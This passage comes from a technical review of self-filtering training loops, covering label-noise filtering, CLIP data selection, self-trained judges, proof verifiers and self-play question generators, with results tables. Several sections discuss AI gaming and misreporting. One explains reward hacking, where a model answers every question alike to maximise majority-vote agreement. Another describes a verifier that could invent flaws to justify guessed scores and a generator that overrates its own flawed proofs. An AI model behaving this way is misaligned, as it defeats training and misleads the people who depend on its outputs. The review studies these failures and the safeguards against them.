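Here ẑ is the latest prediction and α sets how slowly the average changes. The filter keeps a label if it matches the class with the highest averaged score, and deletes it otherwise. Training then continues from the best model so far, using only the kept labels. Every later round filters all the original labels again, so a correct label that the filter rejected early can return. The loop ends when validation accuracy stops improving.

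Averaging helps because predictions for wrongly labelled images tend to fluctuate. If a cat picture is labelled "tiger", training on other cat pictures pushes the prediction towards "cat" and training on the wrong label pushes it back, so a single checkpoint might happen to predict "tiger". Nguyen and colleagues average the network's weights over training too, and train the network to match the averaged copy's predictions on every image, including those whose labels the filter has deleted.

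The table shows test accuracy after they replaced 40% or 80% of the labels with random wrong ones.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-10, 80% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.2% | 41.4% | 53.2% | 19.9% |
| Filtering alone | 87.4% | 49.6% | 61.4% | 23.4% |
| Averaged network alone | 93.7% | 52.5% | 65.9% | 26.3% |
| Averaged network and filtering | 93.8% | 57.4% | 71.7% | 38.6% |
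| The same, filtering by averaged predictions | 93.7% | 69.9% | 72.0% | 42.1% |

Filtering helped in most of these settings, and averaging the predictions mattered most when labels were very noisy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, all of the improvement seems to have come from the averaged network. However, another table in the paper lists that network's accuracy in the same setting as 90.4%, and if that figure is right, filtering added about 3 points.

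Nguyen and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise from 69.9% to 79.9% by using 1,000 correctly labelled validation images instead of 5,000 noisy ones. They conclude that the loop had relied too heavily on the noisy validation set. A rough calculation supports this. If 80% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, an extra point of true accuracy raises the accuracy measured on the noisy set by only 0.11 points. The chance error on 5,000 images is about 0.5 points, which corresponds to nearly 5 points of true accuracy, so a loop that stops at the first apparent decline could easily stop too early.

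Systematic errors were harder to remove than random ones. With a ResNet-34 network on CIFAR-100 and 40% of the labels wrong, the method reached 66.7% accuracy when the wrong labels were random, but only 53.8% when each wrong label was the next class in the list. In both cases, the correct label was still the most common one for each class, but in the second, all the mislabeled images of a class had the same wrong label.

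*Robust Learning under Label Noise with Iterative Noise-Filtering* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports a test in which the loop discarded rejected images completely. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points, and the gains stopped after one round of filtering. The paper gives this as evidence for reconsidering every label. But discarding the images also removed them from the part of training that needs no labels, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the worse results.

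The same version reports an exception with 80% noise on CIFAR-100. Filtering alone raised the accuracy of a small ResNet-18 from 5.3% to 21.3%, but lowered that of a much deeper ResNet-101 from 13.2% to 6.5%. The ResNet-101 started out more accurate, so starting accuracy alone didn't determine whether the loop worked.

Neither version counts how many of the kept labels were correct. Both report that training accuracy approached 100% by the end, and interpret this as a sign that the loop had removed the inconsistent labels. This is weak evidence, because the filter keeps exactly the labels that match the model's predictions, correct or not. Das and colleagues counted the correct labels among those they kept, but only for a single round of filtering.

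### A CLIP model that selects its own training pairs

The most detailed recent test of a loop over a fixed pool uses pictures with captions. CLIP, a type of model introduced by OpenAI, consists of an image network and a text network, which learn to give similar vectors to an image and its caption. Captions from the web often have little to do with the picture, and a common way to remove such pairs is to score them with a trained CLIP model. If the model turns an image into the vector h and its caption into the vector k, the score is their cosine similarity,

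(h · k) / (‖h‖ ‖k‖)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The usual filter for large datasets is OpenAI's own CLIP model, which learned from 400 million pairs that OpenAI hasn't released.

In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could improve its own data filter without a pretrained filter or extra data. They used DataComp, a benchmark that fixes the pool of image-caption pairs and the training procedure, so that only the choice of data varies. It tests each model on 38 classification and retrieval tasks without task-specific training. The small version lists 12.8 million pairs, of which 11.49 million were still online.

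In one experiment, they trained a CLIP model from scratch on the whole pool, scored every pair with it, and kept the top 30%. They then trained a new model from scratch on that subset, rescored the whole pool with it, and repeated the procedure. Every model except the one in the last row saw 12.8 million examples, counting repeats. The scores are averages over the 38 tasks, with standard deviations over three runs.

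| Model | Filter that chose its data | Examples seen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | None | 12.8 million | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 model | 12.8 million | 14.6 ± 0.4 |
| Round 3 | Round 2 model | 12.8 million | 15.4 ± 0.3 |
| Round 4 | Round 3 model | 12.8 million | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 12.8 million | 15.8 ± 0.2 |
| Longer training | None | 51.2 million | 18.4 ± 0.9 |

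The gain from round 1 to round 2 shows only that some filtering beat no filtering. The test of whether the filter improved is to compare the datasets that successive filters chose. Models trained on the data chosen by the round 1, round 2 and round 3 models scored 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6, respectively. The three datasets were the same size and the models trained on them for the same time, so the comparison is fair.

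If the three runs in each row are independent, the rise of 0.8 points is almost three times its standard error, while the rise of 0.2 is smaller than its standard error. So the filter probably improved once, and the next round may have added nothing. DataComp scores vary quite a lot even between models trained on the same data. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) trained at least ten models for each way of filtering a larger DataComp pool and found standard deviations of about 0.3 points. The best of the ten beat their average by 0.6 points, three times the gain in the last round here.

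Still, the loop closed most of the gap to OpenAI's filter. The first filter, trained on raw web data, gave about half the improvement that OpenAI's filter did, and the third gave about nine tenths.

### The same amount of training without a filter

The last row of the table seriously weakens the practical case for this loop. Four rounds of 12.8 million examples add up to 51.2 million. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained one model for the same total on the whole unfiltered pool, and it beat the round 4 model by 2.8 points. The comparison slightly favors the loop, because it leaves out the compute needed to score the whole pool after each round.

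The filter may still have improved. Each new model started from scratch, which made the rounds easy to compare but discarded what the previous model had learned. The round 4 model therefore had only a quarter of the training, and the better data couldn't make up for this.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also don't report using the model that trained for longer to select data. It might be a better filter than the round 3 model, in which case ordinary training would produce a good filter with less compute than repeated filtering.

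### One continuous run with the whole pool mixed in

Because of this result, Nicolicioiu and colleagues don't restart the model in their main method, Self-Filtering. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole pool for long enough that its scores are informative.
2. Score every pair in the pool by cosine similarity and select the top 30% or 40%.
3. Add the selected pairs to the whole pool as a second copy, which doubles their chance of being drawn.
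4. Draw a new training set of the original size from this mixture, continue training the same model on it, and return to step 2.

They mix the whole pool back in because a low score can mean either that the caption doesn't match the image or that the pair is good but too hard for the current model. If the loop removed every low-scoring pair, the model would never learn the hard ones. With the pool mixed in, the model can still learn them, and the filter may then start to select them. OpenAI's CLIP has the same problem on a larger scale. It does poorly on things that became known after its training, such as the game Wordle, so it would tend to reject good pictures of them.

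Mixing also makes the filter much weaker. Since every pair stays in the pool and selected pairs count twice, a filter that selects good pairs at rate b and bad ones at rate a raises the odds of drawing a good pair by a factor of

(1 + b) / (1 + a)

instead of b/a. This factor can't exceed 2, even with a perfect filter. In the earlier example with b = 0.8 and a = 0.4, the training data would be 66% good instead of 75%. Contamination in the training data can therefore never approach zero, however many rounds the loop runs.

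The next table gives results after training on 102.4 million examples, which is eight rounds for Self-Filtering. In ImageNet, one of the 38 tasks, the model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Training data | Average score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 19.0 ± 1.1 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |
| OpenAI's top 30% only | 17.3 ± 0.9 | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
| Whole pool and OpenAI's top 30% | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 9.8 ± 0.0 |
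| Self-Filtering, top 40% | 19.5 ± 1.0 | 9.4 ± 0.1 |
| Self-Filtering, top 30% | 19.2 ± 1.1 | 9.6 ± 0.1 |
| Final Self-Filtering mixture, new model | 19.7 ± 0.9 | 9.9 ± 0.1 |

Self-Filtering beat unfiltered training by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the average score, less than one standard deviation. On ImageNet it gained 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is several times the spread between runs. So the method seems to help slightly with the same number of training examples.

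The last row shows a model trained from scratch on the mixture from the final round. It did at least as well as the model trained through all eight rounds, which suggests that the benefit came from the selected data and not from the order the model saw them in. However, getting that mixture required running the whole loop first, so this result took twice as much training.

A filter might also give high scores to bad pairs because it has memorised them. To test the filter on new data, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used the final model to select from a pool of 12.8 million other pairs. A new model trained on a mixture of this pool and the selected pairs reached 8.6% on ImageNet, against 8.1% with OpenAI's filter and 7.4% with no filter. Memorisation can't explain this improvement, because the filter hadn't been trained on these pairs.

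But the study never counts the filter's errors, and downstream scores are a poor substitute because they also depend on other things. Training on OpenAI's top 30% raised the average score from 13.5 to 15.8 with 12.8 million training examples, but lowered it from 19.0 to 17.3 with 102.4 million, probably because the model saw each selected pair about 30 times. The selection method was the same in both cases, so the filter's error rate can't explain the difference. A dataset can also give better scores because its pairs are easier to learn from or look more like the test images, even if just as many captions are wrong. Checking a few hundred selected pairs by hand after each round would have answered the question more directly.

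### Does a better model make a better filter?

Apple researchers and their colleagues had considered the same loop three years earlier, in *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that one might hope to train better models, use them as better filters, and so obtain even better models, but that "this does not seem to be true". They filtered the medium DataComp pool of 128 million pairs with a range of CLIP models, trained a new model on each selection, and found that a filter's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict that of the model trained on its selection. One filter scored 30% lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's models but selected data just as well. This matches what Feng and colleagues found for news summaries.

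Clean training data for the filter mattered far more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from a high-quality collection and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from the web. The filter's accuracy as a classifier fell steadily as the share of web data grew, but with even a small share, its selections were barely better than no filtering.

A filtering loop that begins with raw web data therefore begins with a poor filter, and removing some of the contamination may hardly improve the filter. If the loop ever got contamination close to zero, though, the filter should improve quickly. The loop of Nicolicioiu and colleagues did better at the start than this would predict. Its first filter was trained only on raw web data and still achieved about half the benefit of OpenAI's. The two studies used different pools and measured success differently, which may explain some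 of the disagreement.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues reply that they claim only that better models tend to be better filters among checkpoints from the same training run, and that models trained separately on different data need more study. They also cite a 2024 paper by Evans and colleagues that found a strong correlation among five filters trained on data from the same source. Fang and colleagues' own results fit this narrower claim. When they improved a filter by standard means, such as altering the training images or training for longer, the models trained on its selections usually improved slightly too. Comparing models with different training data could easily hide such an effect, because the differences in data matter so much.

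This reply resolves the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't show that the loop works. Later checkpoints in a run have trained on more examples as well as better ones, so they might be better filters even without filtering. In the experiment with fresh models, every filter trained on the same number of examples, so the rise from 14.6 to 15.4 is the best evidence in the study that selected data produce a better filter, although longer training produced a much better model.

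Fang and colleagues' best filter got its advantage from outside information. It learned from 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, and then from several smaller labelled datasets. A larger CLIP model trained on the pairs this filter selected from a pool of 12.8 billion reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier DataComp dataset. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the final models. When a small filter can select data for a much larger model, the filter's compute hardly matters, so the comparison with longer training, in which the four-round loop did so badly, becomes much less important.

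### Relabelling the pool instead of discarding items

A loop can also keep every item and correct the labels. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) first have a language model give yes-or-no labels to a collection of texts. They train a classifier on these labels, use it to relabel the whole collection, and repeat this for five rounds.

Training on the pseudo-labels as if they were correct would often just reproduce the language model's mistakes. Asano and colleagues instead use a method that treats the two groups of items, those labelled "yes" and those labelled "no", as two mixtures with different shares of true positives. Suppose 80% of the items in the "yes" group are truly positive, and 30% of those in the "no" group. If L(yes) and L(no) are the average losses in the two groups when one treats every item as positive, the average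 loss on the true positives alone is

1.4 · L(yes) − 0.4 · L(no)

The true negatives cancel out, because 1.4 × 20% equals 0.4 × 70%. A similar formula gives the loss on the true negatives. The classifier can therefore learn from the correct averages without anyone knowing which labels are wrong. The subtracted terms can cause overfitting, so Asano and colleagues use a version that limits how far these terms can push the loss below zero.

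The calculation needs outside information, namely the true shares (80% and 30% in the example). Asano and colleagues estimate them from 50 human-labelled examples. If 25 of these fall in the "yes" group, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, yet the version using these estimates usually ended up close to one that used the exact shares. The formula also assumes that positives in the "yes" group look like positives in the "no" group. If a language model misses one particular kind of positive, this assumption fails and the correction no longer removes the error exactly.

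Asano and colleagues plot accuracy on held-out items with true labels after each round. This is much closer to a filter error rate than the CLIP scores are, because it measures the same classifier that relabels the pool. On most of their six tasks, which range from Romanian satire to protein structure, accuracy kept rising over the five rounds. A competing method that trained only on confident labels improved at detecting fake news with one of the language models, but failed on the satire and safety tasks, where the initial labels were less accurate. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised their own labels, accuracy rose slightly on one of the three harder tasks and fell on the other two.

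Starting accuracy mattered, but there was no clear threshold. The loop barely improved a small Gemma model's fake-news labels, which started about 60% correct, but it improved GPT-4o's labels on the protein task, which started only about 55% correct. When labels are close to chance, the two groups contain nearly the same share of true positives, and the formula has to magnify a tiny difference between them. With shares of 52% and 48%, for example, the weights would be 13 and −12 instead of 1.4 and −0.4, so a small error in the estimated shares could ruin the correction.

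## Does the filter keep up when the model also generates the data?

Filters trained on model-written data have become more accurate on fixed tests for several rounds in a row. In the loop, however, the model writes new and usually harder data each round. A filter can therefore improve on the fixed tests while mislabeling a growing share of the new data.

### Voting on answers and judging them

A language model can filter its own answers in two main ways. In majority voting, it answers the same question many times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. This works only for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and it always rejects a correct answer that isn't the most common one. The other way is to use the model as a judge, which reads a question with one or two answers, writes out its reasoning, and gives a score or picks the better answer. A judge can assess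 an essay or a proof, and it can reject the most common answer if it finds a mistake.

Voting needs no training of its own. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts. A vote over many attempts will almost always be right, and training on the winning answer can raise the model's accuracy on that question to nearly 100%. On another question, the model is right in 30% of its attempts but gives one particular wrong answer in 45%. The vote will usually be wrong, and the same training will make the model stop giving the right answer. Voting helps on balance if the model's most common answer is right on enough questions.

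A judge can improve only by training on examples with known verdicts. If it supplied these verdicts itself, it would learn to repeat its own mistakes. Several methods avoid this by having the model write pairs of answers in which one is meant to be worse, so the label comes from how the model produced the pair.

### Judges trained on deliberately worse answers

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge this way without any human preference labels. They started with 20,582 reasoning questions written by people. The language model Mixtral answered each one, then wrote a slightly different question and a good answer to it. That second answer served as the bad answer to the original question.

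The judge, Llama-3 70B, compared each pair 15 times. The loop kept one judgment that picked the intended answer, along with its reasoning, and dropped the pair if there was none. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original Llama-3 on the kept judgments and used the fine-tuned model as the judge in the next round. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer on three fixed tests.

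| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4% | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| Round 1 | 83.9% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Round 2 | 86.0% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| Round 4 | 87.7% | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Round 5 | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.0% |

On RewardBench, the final judge beat the 85.6% scored by the same Llama-3 model when trained on about 10,000 human annotations. But two thirds of the judge's gain came in the first round, which used Mixtral's judgments, so part of that gain may be knowledge taken from another model. Over the next four rounds, the judge trained on its own judgments and gained another 4.4 points. Those rounds did not improve its agreement with people on MT-Bench.

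The RewardBench gain was also uneven. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training questions were about reasoning. The judge may have learned mainly to detect answers that don't fit the question, since every bad answer in its training data had that flaw.

### Why keeping more data doesn't prove the judge is better

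Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, applied the same idea to answers about images, using Llama-3.2 11B for every step. To make a worse image description, the model changed details such as numbers or object attributes. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times, and the loop paired the majority answer with a randomly chosen different one. The loop kept a pair only if the judge picked the intended answer in both presentation orders.

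Over four rounds, the share of data that the loop kept grew from 19% to 43%. Accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, with a dip in round 3, and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The judge chooses between two answers in these tests, so the final scores were only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on safety questions went from 31.7% to 32.9%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of deliberately harmful answers in their training pairs.

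The growth in kept data shows only that the judge agrees with more of the intended labels, some of which may be wrong. For short-answer questions, the intended answer is the model's own majority answer, so a judge that learned to favour the model's most common mistakes would keep more pairs. The judge could also learn to recognise altered descriptions by some quirk in how the model alters them.

Because each pair is judged in both orders, the share kept could also rise from 19% to 25% if the judge became less biased towards one position, without learning anything about images. If the judge gives one verdict per order, a judge that always picks the first answer keeps no pairs, while one that guesses at random keeps a quarter of them.

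A judge can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which the judge focused on style and missed a text-reading error in one answer. They think this may help explain why, surprisingly, judges trained on majority answers did better on visual questions with short answers than judges trained on answers known to be correct. The loop had also kept more majority-answer pairs, and the advantage shrank when both groups of judges had the same amount of data.

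A small manual check gives more direct evidence of improvement. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the reasoning from later rounds was better in 55% of cases and the reasoning from early rounds in 10%.

### A proof verifier that labels its own training data

The judges in these two studies learned from pairs whose labels came from a fixed recipe. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further and let a filter produce new labels for its own training. Their model writes mathematical proofs, which a program can't simply compare with an answer key. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. Their cycle works as follows:

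1. Mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier learns to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. It trains by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output, here 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's.
2. The verifier could earn this reward by guessing the score and inventing flaws to justify it. So experts also rate a sample of its analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict their ratings. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
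3. A proof generator starts as a copy of the verifier and trains with the verifier's scores as its main reward.
4. The generator's new proofs receive labels, the verifier trains on them, and the cycle returns to step 3.

The generator also has to assess its own proof. The verifier's score for the proof counts for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the generator rates it worthless, and nothing if the generator rates it perfect. But if the verifier misses the flaws, a false proof that the generator rates perfect can earn the full reward of 1, so the verifier has to improve along with the generator.

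Experts could label the new proofs, but the flaws become harder to find as the generator improves. Shao and colleagues replace the experts with repeated sampling. The verifier analyses each proof several times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and the flaw is confirmed if most of the checks agree with it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score have their flaws confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaws are confirmed, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is dropped.

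This needs both models because, without the meta-verifier, more sampling would reduce false accepts but greatly increase false rejects. Suppose the verifier notices a certain flaw in only 20% of its attempts, independently each time. The chance that it misses the flaw in all 16 attempts is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. But if it also invents a flaw in 10% of its analyses of correct proofs, 81% of correct proofs will have an invented flaw in at least one of their 16 analyses. Neither model helps with a flaw that the verifier never notices, because a proof with that flaw passes every attempt and enters the training data as correct.

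In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues say quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figure. They report that the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 once the meta-verifier's rating became part of its reward. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some increase was likely even if experts would have seen no difference. The accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. These figures compare two ways of training the verifier, so they don't show whether its error rate fell from one round of the cycle to the next.

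The contest results are better evidence. The final model searched for proofs until one passed all 64 verification attempts or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts then graded its best proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 attempts, and on the others the model typically pointed out real flaws in its own proofs. False accepts seem to have been rare, but these results test only the final verifier, on a few problems.

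### Harder data can hide a better filter

As a generator improves, its training loop often moves on to harder items, either by design or because it has already accepted the easy ones. This shift can raise the filter's overall error rate even when the filter is improving. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 5% on easy items and from 40% to 35% on hard ones, while hard items grow from 20% to 80% of the data. The overall error rate then rises from 16% to 29%.

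| | Error on easy items | Error on hard items | Share of hard items | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier round | 10% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Later round | 5% | 35% | 80% | 29% |

The filter has improved on both kinds of item, but its total error has almost doubled, so the next model trains on data with 29% wrong labels. The earlier filter would have mislabelled 34% of the later data, which means the harder mix added 18 percentage points of error and the better filter removed 5. Testing whether the filter has improved therefore requires comparing both versions on the same items.

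In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat a model's ability, the reliability of its feedback and the quality of its tasks as three separate things to evaluate.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in a real loop. The method, EasyRL, first trains a model on 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with known answers. The model then answers each of 18,000 harder problems twice. If the two answers agree, the loop accepts that answer as the label. For 30% of the remaining problems, the model sees its earlier answers and either picks one or solves the problem again. The loop then trains the model on these labels and the 2,000 known answers, and leaves the other problems for the next round.

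Yu and colleagues measured label accuracy for the problems each round added and for a fresh selection from the whole pool. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, selecting from the whole pool | 41.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Correct labels, selecting from the remaining problems | 41.1% | 29.5% | 14.1% |
| Problems added from the remaining ones | 7,844 | 4,289 | 1,055 |

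The filter got better on the whole pool, mostly in one step. But the labels it added to the training data got much worse, because the model had already given conflicting answers to every remaining problem. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

The 7B model's average score on five mathematics tests still rose from 45.3% to 46.6% and then 50.6%. But almost all of the last increase came from two small tests, on which the model solved six more problems between them. This is weak evidence that the labels helped, given that 86% of them were wrong. The known answers stayed in the training data throughout, which probably limited the harm from the wrong labels. When Yu and colleagues ran five rounds with a 1.5B model, its score stopped improving after round 3.

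### When the model writes the questions too

EasyRL can return to a fixed pool of problems, but R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with none. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions. Another copy, the solver, answers each question several times, and a majority vote over those answers provides the label. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree with the majority, so it has to write harder questions as the solver improves.

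Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, measured label accuracy in a loop that uses R-Zero's reward for the challenger. After each round, the solver voted on 200 questions written by a challenger, and people verified the reference answers. The votes were right on 83% of questions in round 1 and 65% in round 5. In a separate run with a stricter filter, the solver's average score on mathematics tests peaked in round 3 and then slowly declined. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, ran the original R-Zero loop, and R-Zero's scores peaked in round 2.

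Harder questions explain only part of the loss. Wei, Ding and colleagues also trained a solver with a memory of its recurring mistakes, which the challenger used to write new questions. This solver was right on 72% of the same round 5 questions. A third version, which was right on 75%, also skipped questions on which the top answer had fewer than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. It would skip a 6 to 5 vote but could keep a 6 to 3 vote. Since all three solvers labelled the same questions, the ten-point difference between the first and third must come from how they were trained. With only 200 questions, the three-point difference between the second and third could be chance.

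Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, found an even steeper decline. In their method, one model writes 1,000 questions per round and answers each of them 16 times. The loop then measures how much the answers disagree, using normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log₂ 16) · Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the 16 attempts that gave answer j. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are all different. AERO trains its solver only on questions with H between 0.3 and 0.7. An even split between two answers gives an H of 0.25, so every selected question has at least three different answers, counting all unreadable ones as a single answer. The method therefore skips questions where the model's answers mostly agree, which is where a majority vote is usually most reliable, and questions where the answers are very scattered.

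AERO has the model solve each problem two more times instead of using the vote as the label. Each time, it shows the model a different one of its two most common answers and tells it to assume that the answer is wrong. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label, and otherwise the loop drops the question. Gao and colleagues compared this method with majority voting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

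| Round | Majority vote correct | AERO's label correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

AERO's labels were clearly better from round 2 on, although part of the advantage may come from dropping questions on which the two new solutions disagreed. In the last round, about half of AERO's labels were still wrong. A label counted as wrong if it didn't match the answer of another model, DeepSeek-R1, which probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to harder questions, which is plausible. But their comparison doesn't include the round 1 model's results on the round 5 questions, which would be needed to separate the effect of harder questions from that of a worse filter.

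Despite these labels, the model's average score on nine tests rose from 45.7% to 48.5% in its best round. With majority voting in place of AERO's corrections, it reached 46.9%. Labels that are mostly wrong can still help if their errors are random, as with the AG News labels of Das and colleagues, which were also only about 35% correct. The model also trains on its successful solutions, and it may learn useful habits from them, such as working more carefully, even when the final answer is wrong.

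### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

Majority voting has another problem when the vote is the reward in reinforcement learning. The model earns the full reward if all its attempts give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the extreme case, it could answer every question with the same number. Accuracy would collapse, but agreement would reach 100%, so training would look successful if agreement were the only measure.

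Training longer gives a model more time to find such a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. Yu and colleagues cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a 2025 paper by Shafayat and colleagues on majority-vote rewards, as an example of the problem. R-Zero and AERO are partly protected because both favour questions that the solver answers inconsistently. A solver that always gave the same answer would leave them with few useful questions. However, favouring inconsistent answers also steers the loop away from the questions on which votes are usually most reliable.

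### Checking a judge's training labels from outside

Chu and colleagues designed J-Zero for tasks that have no single right answer, such as creative writing, as well as for mathematics. It adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. The judge's scores are the solver's reward, and the judge itself trains on new pairs of answers in every round. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the labels come from how the models produced the pairs:

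- In role pairs, the solver and the challenger answer the same question, and the label favours the solver, because only the solver has trained to answer questions well.
- In subtask pairs, the challenger splits a question into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The label favours this combined answer over the one that the solver gives in a single attempt.

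To check these labels, Chu and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, and left out ties. In round 1, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels on role pairs but only 21.1% of those on subtask pairs. The solver wasn't yet good enough at the subtasks for the combined answer to be better. Agreement on role pairs later fell to about 66%, which Chu and colleagues attribute to harder questions that neither model could answer well. Agreement on subtask pairs passed 50% in round 4 and later reached 70% to 80%.

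If both kinds of pair were equally common, about 55% of the labels were right at the start and about 70% at the end. So the labels became more accurate overall even though the questions got harder, because the combined answers improved along with the solver. The check has limits because Claude's verdicts are also a model's judgments. If they are biased towards longer answers, for example, they might favour the combined answers for their length alone.

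The check also covers only the labels used to train the judge, not the judge's own scores. Chu and colleagues tested whether retraining the judge helped by repeating the experiment with a fixed judge, using Qwen3-4B as challenger and solver. The table shows average test scores.

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
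| Retrained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The fixed judge provided more than half of the gain on both kinds of task. It was already a capable reward model from other researchers, so the loop started with much outside information. Retraining the judge mattered more for open-ended tasks, and with retraining, scores kept rising through all ten rounds.

The two versions scored about the same for the first three rounds, and then the one with the fixed judge stopped improving. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish. The timing would also fit if retraining couldn't help much until round 4, the first round in which most of the labels on subtask pairs were correct.

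## What happens to errors that the filter shares with the model?

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 30 contain random errors and 10 contain the same systematic error. The model filters its own answers, accepting 80% of the correct ones, 20% of those with random errors and 90% of those with the systematic error. The last rate is high because the model tends to make the same mistake when it checks an answer as when it writes one. It keeps 48 correct answers, 6 with random errors and 9 with the systematic error, so 48 of the 63 kept answers (76.2%) are correct.

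The table continues the calculation, assuming that each new model reproduces the mixture in its training data and that the three acceptance rates stay the same.

| | Correct | Systematic errors | Random errors | Accepted by the next filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| After round 1 | 76.2% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 75.7% |
| After round 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% | 2.5% | 80.2% |
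| After round 3 | 80.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% | 81.5% |
| After round 4 | 78.8% | 21.0% | 0.2% | 82.0% |

The share of systematic errors grows in every round, but at first the loop removes so many random errors that the total error rate still falls from 40% to 19.5%. After round 2, hardly any random errors are left, and the share of correct answers starts to fall. The ratio of correct answers to systematic errors starts at 6 to 1 and shrinks by a ninth per round, so systematic errors outnumber correct answers from round 16 on. Meanwhile, the share of answers that the filter accepts keeps rising towards 90%, which could easily be mistaken for progress.

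The ratio b/a from the odds rule gives no lasting protection either, because it falls from round to round. Counting both kinds of error together, it is 2.1 in the first round, then 1.3, 0.99 and 0.91. The filter still keeps each kind of answer at the same rate, but a growing share of the remaining errors are the kind it tends to keep.

A systematic error won't grow as long as the filter accepts it no more often than it accepts correct answers. If the filter in the example accepted 80% of the systematic errors instead of 90%, the loop would level off at 85.7% correct. If it accepted 70%, the loop would reach 91% correct after four rounds and keep improving.

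In a fixed pool, selection alone can't multiply the error, because the pool never contains more than ten copies of it. Even a filter that removed every random error but kept all ten copies and every correct item would end with 14.3% contamination. But if the loop also relabels the pool, the model can apply its mistake to items that were originally correct.

### Retraining moves the model towards its filter

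Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove where such a loop ends up when the filter never changes. Like Wu and colleagues, they use linear regression, with labels y = xᵀθ\* plus random noise of variance σ². Their filter, the verifier, has its own centre θc, which is its best guess at the true coefficients θ\*. It accepts an item if

|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

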